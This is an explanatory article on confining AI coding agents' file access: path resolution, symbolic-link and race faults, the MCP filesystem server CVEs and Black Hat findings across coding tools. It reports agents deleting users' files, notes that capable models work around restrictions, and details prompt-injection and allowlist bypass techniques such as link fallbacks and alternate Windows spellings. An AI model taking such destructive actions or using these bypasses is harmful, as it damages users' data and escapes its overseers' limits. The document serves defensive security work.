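# Filesystem sandboxing of AI-generated commands: directory jails, containers, user namespaces and path checks

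## How a command reaches a file, and who can refuse it

Filesystem sandboxing confines a program so that it can read or change only the files someone has chosen for it. The practice is decades older than AI coding agents, but they are a new and rather demanding use for it. A coding agent is a language model connected to ordinary software that carries out what the model writes. When a developer asks it to fix a bug, it reads and edits source files and runs commands to test the result, usually on a machine that also holds private keys, saved passwords and other people's work.

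The *agent program* is the ordinary software around the model, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI. The *workspace* is the directory, usually a code project, where the user wants the agent to work. A *working-directory jail* is any rule that a command or file tool may touch only the workspace. A few lines of code that compare path names can enforce a jail, and so can a whole virtual machine. The differences are easiest to see by following a single command to the disk.

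### From the model's text to the open call

Suppose Ana keeps a project in `/home/ana/shop` and asks her agent what remains to be done. The agent program sends her question to the model, together with a description of the available tools. The model can only return text, so it cannot open a file itself. Here it returns a structured request for the shell tool with the argument `cat notes/todo.txt` (`cat` prints the content of a file). The agent program parses this output, extracts the tool call and its arguments, executes the call, and appends the result to the messages that the model reads on its next turn. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes this cycle for general-purpose assistants, and it is the same for coding agents.

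To execute the call, the agent program starts a shell, the program that interprets command lines, and passes it the string. Before running anything, the shell splits the line into words, replaces `~` and `$HOME` with the path of the user's home directory, and expands `*` into a list of matching file names. Ana's command contains none of these, so the shell starts `cat` with one argument, the text `notes/todo.txt`. `cat` then makes a system call, `open`, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel finds the file, checks that the process may read it, and returns a number that `cat` can use to read the content.

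That check depends on the user and group IDs of the process. According to the Linux manual page *path_resolution(7)*, a file has three sets of three permission bits. The kernel uses the first set if the process's user ID matches the file's owner, the second if the user ID doesn't match but one of the process's group IDs matches the file's group, and the third otherwise. The bits in each set grant permission to read, write and execute the file, though for a directory the execute bit grants permission to search it. The check doesn't consider which program is running or who suggested the command.

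A process also passes its user ID to every process it starts. The agent program got Ana's ID from her terminal, the shell got it from the agent program, and `cat` got it from the shell. So `cat` can read the to-do list, but it can also read Ana's private SSH key, which lets her log in to other machines and which the permission bits allow only her to read. If the model had asked for a test suite that starts twenty programs, all twenty would have the same access. According to NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, the root of the problem is that agents run command-line tools with the same permissions and entitlements as the user.

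Most agent programs also give the model tools for reading and editing files. When the model uses one, the agent program opens the file itself, without a shell, but the open call and the permission check are the same.

### How Linux resolves a path

A path is text that the kernel resolves to a file by looking up one name at a time. An absolute path begins with a slash, and the kernel starts from the process's root directory, normally the top of the whole file tree. Any other path is relative, and the kernel starts from the process's working directory, which a process inherits from its parent and can change. Ana's agent program started the shell in `/home/ana/shop`, so to resolve `notes/todo.txt` the kernel looks up `notes` there, then looks up `todo.txt` inside `notes`. At each directory, it checks that the process has permission to search it. If the shell had first changed to `/home/ana/photos`,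 `notes/todo.txt` would have referred to a different file, or to none.

The working directory is the starting point for relative paths, but it doesn't restrict which files a command can reach. `..` means the parent directory, so `../photos/cat.jpg` leads from the workspace to `/home/ana/photos/cat.jpg`. A path can keep going up this way until it reaches the root, where the kernel treats `/..` as `/`.

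Symbolic links make a path's text an even less reliable guide to the file it reaches. A symbolic link is a file whose content is another path. If the workspace contains a link named `assets` whose content is `/home/ana/photos`, the kernel resolves that content when the walk reaches `assets` and continues from there. The path `assets/cat.jpg` therefore leads to `/home/ana/photos/cat.jpg`, although nothing in its text points outside the workspace.

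Given the path `assets/../list.txt`, the kernel follows the `assets` link to `/home/ana/photos`, moves up to its parent, `/home/ana`, and opens `/home/ana/list.txt`. A person reading the path, or a program that cancels each `..` against the name before it, would instead arrive at `/home/ana/shop/list.txt`. Links can also lead to further links, and Linux returns an error after following 40 of them in one path.

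The *canonical path* is the absolute path left after resolving every `..`, relative part and symbolic link by the kernel's rules. A check on any other form of the path may test a different file from the one the kernel will open. This is one problem with prefix checks, which test whether a path's text begins with the text of an allowed directory. Working out the canonical path takes some care. According to *path_resolution(7)*, the last component need not exist, because the call may be about to create it, and some system calls act on a final link itself while others act on its target.

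Windows has a similar feature called a junction, a folder that points to another folder. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a case, taken from a since-deleted Reddit post, in which a developer had told Claude Code to work on copies and leave the live files alone. The test copy contained 614 junctions, and the agent's clean-up followed them and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes.

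An *inode* is the filesystem's record of one file, which holds its owner, permission bits, size and the location of its data. A directory is essentially a list of names, each paired with an inode number, so one file can have several names. A successful open call gives the process an *open file descriptor*, the number mentioned above, which refers to the file that the kernel found. If somebody then renames `todo.txt` and puts another file in its place, `cat` continues to read the original.

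The kernel resolves a path again each time it is used, so the same path can lead to different files. If the agent program resolves `assets/cat.jpg`, approves the result, and then opens the file by the same path, another process may have pointed `assets` somewhere else in the meantime. This is a *check-to-use race*, often called TOCTOU ("time of check to time of use") in security literature. To avoid it, a program can open the file first and then inspect what it opened, or it can have the kernel enforce the restriction. The newer call `openat2` has options that make the kernel refuse symbolic links during the lookup or treat a given directory as the root for that lookup.

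### Where a refusal can happen

The model was the first of several points at which Ana's command could have stopped. A system prompt or an instruction file in the project can include an instruction to stay inside the workspace, and training encourages the same behaviour. Pirch and colleagues observe that such files guide the model's output but don't enforce anything, and that later text can override them. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* makes the same point about all defences in the model. It reports that on a benchmark of attacks by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in roughly 0.1% of single attempts, and in about 5–6% of cases when they had 100 attempts and could adapt. Both figures are good, but the second matters more when an attacker can keep trying.

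The agent program can also refuse a command. It might allow `cat` but block `rm`, which deletes files. It has the exact path when it checks a file tool call, but for a shell command it has only text that the shell has not yet expanded. The text of a command like `make test` reveals almost nothing about its effect, which depends on a build file that the agent may have just edited. NVIDIA warns that once control passes to a subprocess, the application can neither observe nor control what follows, and attackers exploit this by using a permitted tool to reach a forbidden one.

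The user can also refuse a command if the agent program shows it for approval. People who approve commands all day stop reading them, and even close reading can miss a dangerous command. In *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows*, a 2026 thread on the forum of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, a user described an agent that tried to delete one folder but began deleting from the root of drive D: instead, because quotation marks were mishandled between two Windows command interpreters. A reply on Cursor's behalf conceded that review before approval does not catch this well, because the command looks fine until its path is reduced to the drive root.

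The kernel acts after all of these. Besides the ordinary permission check, it can apply narrower rules to a chosen process and everything that process starts, as Landlock does on Linux and Seatbelt does on macOS. Linux namespaces can also give a process its own file tree. The kernel applies such a rule at the open call, after the shell has finished its expansions and while the kernel itself is resolving links, so a command can't get around the rule by spelling a path oddly or running through a long chain of other programs. The rule can still name the wrong files, and kernels have bugs.

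A hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, adds a further barrier. A command inside a virtual machine makes its system calls to a separate guest kernel, which can't open files on the host unless they have been shared with the machine. If the command takes over the guest kernel, it must still get past the hypervisor.

An *enforced limit* is applied by a component that the confined command cannot alter or bypass, normally the kernel or a hypervisor. An *advisory limit* depends on the model applying it correctly, the agent program interpreting the command correctly, or the user paying attention. A path check inside a file tool is advisory because, although the model cannot switch it off, it works only if the agent program interprets the path exactly as the kernel will.

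A kernel sandbox restricts every command that starts inside it, but whether a command starts there can depend on a decision the kernel doesn't enforce. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), Codex runs commands on the user's own machine inside a kernel sandbox by default, but if a command fails there, the user may approve running it outside. Anthropic describes a similar arrangement in Claude Code, where a process outside the sandbox decides whether to apply it to each command.

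### Accident, prompt injection and detours

An enforced limit works the same way whatever has gone wrong in the layers above it, but how well an advisory limit works depends on the source of the harm.

An agent can destroy files by accident, without an attacker. OpenAI warns that a simple instruction such as "clean the folder" can conceal commands that destroy data. In July 2026, several people reported that Codex, running the model GPT-5.6, had deleted their files. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex at OpenAI, said the company had found that most of the deletions happened in full access mode, with no sandbox or automatic review (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). He said the model had tried to redefine `HOME` as a temporary directory and had deleted the real home directory by mistake.

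`HOME` is an environment variable, a named value that a process passes to its children, and it normally holds the path of the user's home directory. Programmers often point it at a scratch directory for a test and delete that directory afterwards. The new value lasts only in the shell that set it and in that shell's children. Many agent programs start a fresh shell for each command, where `HOME` has its old value again, so a clean-up that deletes `$HOME` can delete the real home directory. Other mistakes can have the same result. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* records a report by Matt Shumer, an AI investor, that a review sub-agent expanded `$HOME` wrongly during a clean-up and deleted most of the files in his Mac home directory before he could stop it.

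File permissions could not have protected those files, because the command ran as the user who owned them. With the sandbox and the review both off, the only remaining check was the model that had just produced the faulty command. A kernel rule allowing writes only in the workspace would have blocked all deletions outside it, however the shell had expanded the variable.

The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reported that OpenAI said this should not happen even in the unprotected mode, and promised extra safeguards. According to the second-hand account in Renascence's *OpenAI fixes Codex bug that deleted user files without consent*, one safeguard is that Codex now verifies the target of a deletion command before running it. This check is useful, but if the agent program performs it, it is another advisory limit, because the program has to recognise the deletion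 and work out the target correctly.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a pre-release test for a related fault, which checked whether the model could finish a task without overwriting the user's changes. The flagship version, Sol, scored slightly below its predecessor at avoiding overwrites and level with it on a score that also counted finishing the task. A model could do well on this test and still run a command with a wrongly expanded variable.

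*Prompt injection* is text from an outsider, in material the model reads, that gets the model to follow the outsider's instructions. The carriers NVIDIA lists include code repositories, pull requests (proposed code changes), project histories, the instruction files that agents load, and replies from external tools. All of this reaches the model as text alongside the user's request. Pirch and colleagues found that each of the four assistants they examined put trusted and untrusted data into one shared context. Any command the model then produces runs with the user's permissions.

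Sometimes the user pastes in the harmful instructions. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic persuaded an employee by email to paste a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt included instructions to read a file of cloud credentials and send its contents to an outside address, mixed in with routine set-up steps. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic's defences in the model rely on what the user intends, and here the user had apparently asked for the upload. Anthropic concluded that only limits in the environment would have prevented it, namely network controls that block the upload and a filesystem boundary that stops Claude from reading the credentials.

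A model can also bypass an obstacle to finish its task. Anthropic reports that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions, often ones nobody had thought to write down.

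## The MCP filesystem server: a path check that compared strings

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic published in 2024, lets an agent program offer the model tools from separate programs. The agent program is the client, and each separate program is a server. One server might query a database and another might manage a code repository, and any client that follows the standard can use both. Anthropic also published reference servers as examples for other developers. One of these, the filesystem server, uses only its own code to restrict the model to chosen directories.

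The server's documentation, reproduced in Glama's *Filesystem MCP Server*, lists thirteen tools for reading, writing, editing, moving and searching files. The user names the allowed directories on the command line when starting the server. A client can also send a list of directories, known as *roots*, which replaces the command-line list. The Model Context Protocol specification describes roots as guidance rather than access control, and the protocol does not enforce them. The July 2026 version of the specification deprecates roots and recommends passing directories through tool parameters or the server's configuration instead.

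Whichever list the server uses, the kernel does not enforce it and will open any file that the user has permission to open. Like other path checks inside file tools, the list is an advisory limit.

The server checks requested paths in a function named `validatePath`. *EscapeRoute*, a report by Elad Beber for the security company Cymulate, described two faults in that function, which are listed in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-53110 and CVE-2025-53109.

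### Sibling directories with a shared beginning

Suppose the user allows `/tmp/allowed_dir`, and a second directory, `/tmp/allowed_dir_private`, happens to sit beside it. The faulty test, reduced to its essentials, was a prefix check:

```
allowed   = "/tmp/allowed_dir"
requested = "/tmp/allowed_dir_private/plan.txt"

if requested starts with allowed:
    permit
```

The first sixteen characters of the requested path match the allowed path, so the test permits the request. The kernel treats a slash as a separator between names, but a string comparison treats it like any other character, and the test does not check whether the name `allowed_dir` ends where the match ends.

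Before checking the path, the server made it absolute and resolved each `..`, so a request for `/tmp/allowed_dir/../other` became `/tmp/other` and failed the check. CVE-2025-53110 therefore exposed only sibling files and directories whose names began with the allowed directory's name, such as `/tmp/allowed_dir.zip`.

Names like these are common, because people often label a copy by adding something to the original name. *Anthropic Filesystem MCP Server*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red which reports the same fault, found independently, gives the example of a user who allows `/mnt/finance/data` and also exposes `/mnt/finance/data-archived`. Even without an attacker, a model searching for an older version of a file could end up reading the archive, and the user would see no error.

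One repair is to add a trailing slash to the allowed directory's path before comparing. Paths inside `/tmp/allowed_dir_private` then fail the check because they don't begin with `/tmp/allowed_dir/`. The allowed directory's own path doesn't begin with that text either, so the check must also accept an exact match. A third-party server on Glama tests for both conditions. The root directory needs an exception because its path is already a slash, and adding another gives `//`, which no cleaned path begins with.

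A comparison by component avoids these special cases:

```
function is_inside(requested, allowed):
    r = split requested at "/"    # tmp, allowed_dir_private, plan.txt
    a = split allowed at "/"      # tmp, allowed_dir
    return the first length(a) items of r equal a
```

The second items differ, so the function returns false. For `/tmp/allowed_dir/plan.txt` they match, and it returns true. If the allowed directory is the root, `a` is empty and every absolute path passes, which is correct.

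Claude Code, another Anthropic product, had the same fault in its path validation. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-54794 Detail* (2025) attributes it to prefix matching where the program should have compared canonical paths. The allowed directory was Claude Code's working directory, so a session in `/home/ana/shop` could have reached `/home/ana/shop-old`. Any programmer might write such a check, and it works on every path a casual test would try. To exploit it, an attacker needed a directory with a matching prefix to exist, or a way to create one, and also needed to get untrusted text into the model's context. Anthropic fixed the fault in version 0.2.111, and GitLab's *CVE-2025-54794* (2025) notes that users with automatic updates received the fix automatically. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-31834 · Anthropic · Claude-Code* (2025) credits this discovery to Beber as well.

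### The link check and its error handler

A correct comparison of components is still a comparison of text, and a symbolic link can lead somewhere that the text doesn't mention. The filesystem server's programmers had allowed for this. After the first check, `validatePath` resolved all the links in the path and checked the result as well. CVE-2025-53109 arose from what the function did when this second check failed. In outline, and with the prefix test already replaced by the sound one above, the code was:

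```
try:
    real = resolve_links(requested)
    if not is_inside(real, allowed):
        raise error "link target outside allowed directories"
    return real

on any error:
    # meant for new files that do not exist yet
    parent = resolve_links(parent_of(requested))
    if not is_inside(parent, allowed):
        raise error "parent outside allowed directories"
    return requested
```

Suppose `/tmp/allowed_dir/summary.txt` is a symbolic link to `/tmp/reports/june.txt`. The function resolves the link and correctly raises an error because the target is outside the allowed directory. But the error handler catches every error from the block above it, including this one.

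The handler is meant for creating new files. Link resolution fails when the file doesn't exist yet, so it makes sense to check the directory that will hold it. Here the handler takes the parent of the requested path, `/tmp/allowed_dir`, finds that it is allowed, and returns the original, unresolved path. The server opens `/tmp/allowed_dir/summary.txt`, the kernel follows the link, and the model receives the contents of `june.txt`.

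The fault occurred only when the link was the last name in the path. If `assets` inside the allowed directory was a link to `/tmp/photos` and the model asked for `assets/cat.jpg`, the handler resolved the parent to `/tmp/photos` and refused. The code then caught that error too, and reported that the parent directory did not exist. A programmer who tested the check this way would have seen a refusal and might reasonably have concluded that links were safe.

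To fix the handler, a programmer has to make it distinguish between errors, so that it checks the parent directory after "No such file" but ends the request after a refusal.

None of the server's thirteen tools creates a symbolic link, so the link has to come from somewhere else, which is not hard to arrange on a developer's machine. Git stores symbolic links, so a cloned project can contain one, and an agent with shell access can create one with a single command. In Beber's demonstration, a low-privilege local account created the link, and Claude was running for a more privileged user. The server then returned the contents of a protected system file.

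Beber then showed that this kind of write access can be enough to run programs. The server used a link to write to a file that macOS acts on at login, and the Calculator opened at the next login. This worked even though the server had no tool for running commands, because another program relied on the file it had changed.

During these tests, the server returned the contents of a directory that was not on Claude's list of allowed directories. Claude then checked the list again with the server's own tool and remarked that this might be a security vulnerability.

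### Versions and severity scores

Beber reported both faults on 30 March 2025. Anthropic acknowledged them on 1 May and released the fix on 1 July, in version 2025.7.1. Embrace The Red, which had reported the prefix fault again on 1 June, says the fix came with a rewrite of large parts of the server to support roots.

The records differ slightly on older releases because the project had switched from ordinary version numbers to dates. OSV's *GHSA-hc55-p739-j48w* (2025), a copy of GitHub's advisory on the prefix fault, puts the boundary at 0.6.3 in its text but lists 0.6.2 as the last affected release of the old series. OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) gives 0.6.4 for the link fault. Every record lists 2025.7.1 as a fixed version, so it is the safe one to use as a reference.

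The severity scores, which use the 0-to-10 scale of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, differ more. GitHub gave both faults 7.3, and the advisory for the link fault, OSV's *GHSA-q66q-fx2p-7w4m* (2025), has the same breakdown as the one for the prefix fault. In a post that Intruder reproduces, Beber gave the prefix fault 7.3 but the link fault 8.4. NVD's *CVE-2025-53109 Detail* (2025) also shows 7.3, but this is GitHub's figure, and NVD had not made its own assessment.

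Beber's ranking seems better. The prefix fault exposes only neighbouring paths whose names begin the same way, whereas a link can point to any file the user can open. GitHub scored the Claude Code fault 7.7. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54794* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists that score beside a 9.1 under an older version of the scoring system. None of these scores reflects what is stored next to a given user's workspace.

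### The order of operations

Together, the two repairs give a sequence in which each step depends on the one before:

```
base   = resolve_links(make_absolute(allowed))
target = resolve_links(make_absolute(requested))

if not is_inside(target, base):
    refuse
open target
```

The server first has to make the path absolute, because the model may have written it relative to a different working directory. It then has to resolve any links to get the canonical path, and only after that compare the path with the allowed directories, component by component. Finally, it should open the path it checked. The old server's error handler returned the original path instead, so the kernel followed a link that the check had already rejected.

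The program needs to resolve links in the allowed directory as well as in the requested path. On macOS, for example, `/tmp` is a link to `/private/tmp`. If a program resolves only the requested path, it will compare `/private/tmp/allowed_dir/plan.txt` with `/tmp/allowed_dir` and refuse a legitimate file. This mistake fails safely, but a user who keeps running into it may allow a much larger directory.

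MCP's official Python library now includes a function, `safe_join`, that follows this order. According to Model Context Protocol's *path_security*, it takes a base directory and a relative path. It first rejects absolute paths, because Python's own joining operation silently drops the base when given one. For example, joining `/data/docs` and `/tmp/list.txt` gives `/tmp/list.txt`. It then resolves the base, joins the two paths, resolves the result, compares by component and returns the resolved path. The library also has a simpler function that only checks the path's text for `..`. It too works by component, so it accepts a harmless name like `1.0..2.0`, but it cannot detect links, and the documentation directs programmers to `safe_join` for file access.

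### Other servers with the same faults

Many developers have written their own MCP file servers, and some repeated the mistakes after Anthropic had fixed the reference version. In April 2026, *Submit #803495* (LargeW, 2026) reported a faulty prefix check in a Python server by the developer geekgod382. One helper function guarded reading, writing, deleting, moving and copying, so the fault affected all of them. The default allowed directory was the user's home, so a server limited to `/home/alice` also admitted `/home/alice_backup`. The helper made paths absolute without resolving links, so it could not have caught a link out of the directory either. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-7400 Detail*, version 1.1.0 fixes the fault, which has a severity score of 5.5.

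GCVE's *GHSA-77JM-6QR9-XF3J* (2026) describes another server, version 0.5.8 of `@sylphxltd/filesystem-mcp`, which checked the path before resolving links instead of after, then passed it to a read function that followed them.

Anthropic's reference server for Git, the version-control system, had a more basic flaw. Users could start it with an option meant to restrict it to one repository, but the server did not check the paths in later tool calls against that setting, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025). The fix resolves both paths, including any links, and then checks that the requested path is inside the allowed repository. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic's Official Git MCP Server* lists a first report on 24 June 2025, which the recipients classed as informative the next day, and a fix on 17 December.

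In September 2026, Openwall (2026) published a report of a link escape in another MCP file tool. The person who found it had also examined other servers and concluded that the problem was not systemic. The reference filesystem server, which has about 2.8 million downloads a month, now checks the resolved path of each entry when it walks a directory tree, and two third-party servers had comparable protection.

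### Gaps that remain after a correct check

Even `safe_join` checks the path only at the moment it runs. Its documentation warns that another process could replace a directory with a link before the caller opens the file, which is the check-to-use race again. The documentation suggests opening the file with `O_NOFOLLOW`, but on Linux this option rejects a link only in the last component of the path, so it would not stop the swapped directory. The other suggestion, to use the operating system's own means of confining a path, is stronger.

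A hard link, which is a second name for the same inode, also defeats this method. If one name is inside the workspace and the other is outside, the inside name is already a canonical path, so the check passes. Linux restricts who can create hard links to other users' files, but it usually doesn't stop a user's agent from linking to that user's own files.

The check also covers only the tools that call it. If the same agent has a shell, `cat` can open a file that the filesystem server has just refused, because shell commands don't go through the server's check. The server's documentation describes how to run the server in a Docker container that contains only the chosen directories, optionally read-only, so that the kernel also limits which files the server can reach. A faulty prefix check inside such a container could still approve the wrong path, but the user's other files would not be there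 to open.

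## The Black Hat Asia 2026 findings: path checks in fifteen coding tools

Coding agents usually come with their own file tools, so a user who never installs the MCP filesystem server still depends on the path checks in those tools. In *Bad Vibes*, a 2026 talk at the security conference Black Hat Asia, Ashkenazi and Tsukerman described faults in more than twenty products, from code editors to command-line agents. They had sent vendors at least 81 reports before they stopped counting. The talk's abstract (Black Hat, *Bad Vibes*, 2026) had put the number at over 70.

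The two researchers assumed that a prompt injection had already succeeded and that the attacker could choose the model's tool calls. They looked for calls that an agent program would carry out without asking the user, or despite a rule against them. They sorted the results into three groups. A command injection gets an unapproved command past a check on the command's text. A file-access fault lets a file tool access something it should refuse, and a sandbox fault lets a command escape limits set by the operating system. The table shows the five products in which they found all or most of these, with the totals for every product.

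| | Command injection | File access | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| OpenAI Codex | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Cursor | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| Gemini CLI | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Google Antigravity | none listed | 3 | 2 |
| All products, reports | 26 | 43 | 13 |
| All products, CVE numbers | 7 | 9 | 1 |

The total of 43 for fifteen products comes from the slides, but the rows behind it add up to 42, which would make exactly 81 reports. The slides also include a count of 18 CVE numbers, some reserved and not yet public, but the tables account for only 17.

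These counts are a poor way to rank the products. Codex had ten reports and no CVE number, and Ashkenazi and Tsukerman warn that a product with few CVE numbers probably has more than a few vulnerabilities. They found that most of the large vendors fixed faults quickly but were slow to assign CVE numbers. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Cursor paid them about $50,000 in rewards. Other vendors did not accept that running commands through prompt injection is a severe problem.

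In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied eight coding agents, which they did not name because disclosure was still under way. They intercepted the messages between each agent and its model, read the source code where they could, and reverse-engineered much of the rest. They found 15 security issues and combined them to run commands of their choice in five agents and to extract files from anywhere on the machine in four, all without user approval.

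Three of the eight agents read files outside the workspace without asking, and one of them also wrote there. All but one of the agents with file tools mishandled symbolic links that led out of the workspace. Yet this fault has no separate entry in the team's list of 15, which omits anything the vendors called intended behaviour. The two studies counted different things in different products, so the rise from 15 to 81 doesn't show that security declined.

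Asking the user to approve a write is little help if the dialog names the wrong file. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) describes a disclosure in which six assistants wrote through a project file that was a link into the user's home directory. Their approval dialogs showed the name of the link instead of the file it pointed to.

### One file, many names

Many of the file-access faults involved files inside the workspace. An agent program's settings, for example, are often stored in the project directory and can list programs to start at launch or tools that need no approval. A model that can edit those settings can give itself more permissions. Vendors therefore treat such a file as a *protected path*, which stays read-only even though the agent may write elsewhere in the workspace.

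The usual way to protect it is to compare the requested path with a list of forbidden endings. Suppose Ana works on Windows, in `C:\shop`, and her agent program must not change `holiday-plans\list.txt`. After turning backslashes into slashes, it runs this check:

```
if path ends with "/holiday-plans/list.txt":
    refuse
```

Ashkenazi and Tsukerman found that agent programs usually handled trivial variants, such as an extra `./` in the middle. They did much worse with variants that only the filesystem recognises as equal. Each of these can reach Ana's list, and none has the forbidden ending:

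| Spelling | Why it reaches the same file |
|---|---|
| `C:/shop/holiday-plans/LIST.txt` | the disk ignores letter case |
| `C:/shop/HOLIDA~1/list.txt` | Windows keeps a short alias for the long name |
| `C:/shop/holiday-plans/list.txt::$DATA` | the suffix names the file's ordinary content |

Microsoft's *Naming Files, Paths, and Namespaces* tells programmers not to assume case sensitivity, and to treat `OSCAR`, `Oscar` and `oscar` as the same name. The short filename alias dates from MS-DOS, which limited names to eight characters plus a three-character extension. Windows may still create an alias for each longer name, but an administrator can turn this off, so a path check that passes its tests on one machine may fail on another.

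The `::$DATA` suffix comes from NTFS, the standard Windows filesystem, in which a file can hold several streams of data. The main stream has no name, so the full name of `sample.txt` is `sample.txt::$DATA`, according to Microsoft's description of the format. Directories have equivalent long forms.

Cursor had the case fault in versions up to 1.6.23. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-59944* (2025), its checks on protected files were case-sensitive, so an injected prompt could lead to changes to those files on a case-insensitive filesystem. The security company Lakera reports that version 1.7 normalised paths and ignored case when comparing them. This fixes the case fault, but ignoring case doesn't match the short name `HOLIDA~1` to `holiday-plans`.

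Unicode adds further aliases. On the Mac filesystem APFS, a file name containing `ß` can collide with one containing `ss`. NVD's *CVE-2026-23950 Detail* describes a resulting flaw in node-tar, a library for unpacking archives. The library reserves each path while working on it so that two operations can't interfere, but it treated the colliding names as separate files and let both operations proceed.

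When paths have unusual spellings, a list of allowed directories is safer than a list of forbidden names. If Ana's jail compares `C:/SHOP/notes.txt` with `C:/shop` letter by letter, it refuses a legitimate file, and she notices and complains. The check on endings permits any name that isn't on its list, so to make it safe, its programmer would have to know every alias that every supported filesystem accepts.

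If a file already exists, a program can avoid the spelling problem by opening the requested file and comparing its device and inode numbers with those of the protected one. This also catches hard links, which comparing names cannot do. Resolving the path first also helps. Commey, whose experimental system for confining agents runs on macOS, notes that the path-resolving function there returns each name with the capitalization stored on disk.

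A file that doesn't exist yet has no inode or stored spelling for a path check to compare. This left a gap in Commey's own system, which protected an editor's settings directory by name but allowed a request to create the directory with its name in capitals. The editor would then have opened that directory as its own. Commey now ignores case when matching all such rules.

### When the file does not exist yet

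New files cause a more serious problem for link resolution. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) found agent systems that checked only the unresolved path, and advises passing every file request through `realpath`, the standard function for working out a canonical path. But `realpath` commonly reports an error when nothing exists at the path, and agents create files all day, so the program has to do something with that error. A common answer looks like this:

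```
try:
    target = resolve_links(requested)
on "no such file":
    target = requested        # nothing there to resolve
if not is_inside(target, workspace):
    refuse
write to target
```

The comment is wrong, because only the last name is missing and there may be a link earlier in the path. Suppose again that `assets` in Ana's workspace, `/home/ana/shop`, is a link to `/home/ana/photos`:

1. The model asks to create `/home/ana/shop/assets/captions.txt`.
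2. The agent program tries to resolve the path. The photo directory has no `captions.txt`, so it gets the error "no such file".
3. It falls back to the text it started with, which lies inside `/home/ana/shop` by any comparison, and approves the request.
4. It opens that path for writing. The kernel follows `assets` and creates `/home/ana/photos/captions.txt`.

Ashkenazi and Tsukerman found this fallback in most agents. Exploiting it works every time, needs no precise timing, and lets an attacker create a new file anywhere the user can write. The attacker can't overwrite an existing file this way, because the path then resolves normally and the check rejects it. But the system starts programs from some directories at login, so creating a new file in one of them is enough to run the attacker's code.

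The old MCP filesystem server, for all its faults, would have refused this request, because its error handler resolved the parent directory. A complete repair has to go further, since the parent may be missing too. The program looks for the deepest part of the path that exists, resolves that part, and puts the missing names back on the end:

```
rest = []
p = make_absolute(requested)
while there is no entry at p:       # a link counts as an entry
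    move the last name of p to the front of rest
    p = parent_of(p)
if rest contains "..":
    refuse
target = resolve_links(p) + rest
```

For Ana's request, `p` stops at `assets` and `target` becomes `/home/ana/photos/captions.txt`, which the comparison rejects. Commey's system follows the same rule, including the ban on `..` among the missing names.

If `draft.txt` in the workspace is a link to a file that doesn't exist yet, most functions that test whether a file exists follow the link and return false. The loop would then treat `draft.txt` as an ordinary missing name, and the kernel would later create the link's target. The program must check the link itself and refuse the path if the link's target doesn't exist. Docs.rs' *path_jail 0.4.0*, the documentation for a Rust path-checking library, lists broken links among the cases the library blocks.

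### When the file changes after the check

Even a program that works out the canonical path correctly is left holding a piece of text, and a check-to-use race can change what that text refers to. With ordinary names, it can go like this:

| Time | Agent program | Another process |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | resolves `/home/ana/shop/notes/list.txt`, which contains no links | |
| 2 | finds it inside the workspace and approves it | |
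| 3 | | renames `notes` to `old-notes` and makes `notes` a link to `/home/ana/photos` |
| 4 | opens `/home/ana/shop/notes/list.txt` and gets `/home/ana/photos/list.txt` | |

The check at time 2 was correct, but the path led somewhere else by the time the kernel resolved it again at time 4. *Traversal-resistant file APIs* (Neil, 2025), an article for Go programmers, shows the same sequence in a few lines of code. A program can resolve all the links, confirm that the result is local, and still open the wrong file on the next line.

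The other process could be harmless. For example, switching branches in Git can replace a directory with a link while an agent is working. But it could also be a script that the agent started and left running, which an attacker could use to make the swap.

Until vendors added sandboxes, this hardly mattered, because a command that could link to a file could also write to it directly. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman point out that sandboxing changed this. A sandboxed command can create a link to a forbidden place but can't write through it. The agent program's file tools can't create links, but they run outside the sandbox and follow them. Vulners' *GHSA-VP62-R36R-9XQP Claude Code* records that this combination allowed writing outside the workspace in Claude Code. The researchers also found a way to widen a sandbox when the agent program follows a link to build the sandbox's profile.

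An early version of Commey's system opened the canonical path with `O_NOFOLLOW`, which rejects a link only in the last position of the path. A process left behind by a command could therefore exploit a race by swapping a directory higher up. With the later defences removed, the swap succeeded in all 10 trials. It never succeeded when the system either opened the path one directory at a time or stopped commands from leaving processes behind.

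### What the text of a command leaves out

File tools receive a path, but for a shell command the agent program has only a line of unexpanded text. Many products compare this line with an allowlist, a list of commands that need no approval. For the check to work, the agent program must parse the line exactly as the shell will.

Lee and colleagues tested how their eight agents handled characters that have a special meaning in Bash, a common shell. Two agents asked the user whenever one appeared, two didn't look for them, and the other four missed some. One overlooked the line break, which ends one command and starts another, so an unapproved command could run if it was on the line after an allowed one. Another agent searched for an allowed word anywhere in the line. If `echo` was on its list, it would have approved `date # echo`, even though the shell runs `date` and ignores the rest as a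 comment.

A programmer can fix these faults one at a time. Other information is simply not in the text. Consider a few harmless commands that an agent might run in Ana's workspace:

- `cat notes/$MONTH.txt` opens a file whose name depends on a variable.
- `cat notes/*.txt` opens whatever matches at that moment, including links.
- `cat "$(head -n 1 index.txt)"` runs `head` first, takes the first line of `index.txt`, and opens the file named there. To predict the result, the agent program would have to read `index.txt` itself and hope that it doesn't change.
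- `python3 tidy.py` opens whatever files the script opens, and the agent may have written the script a minute ago.

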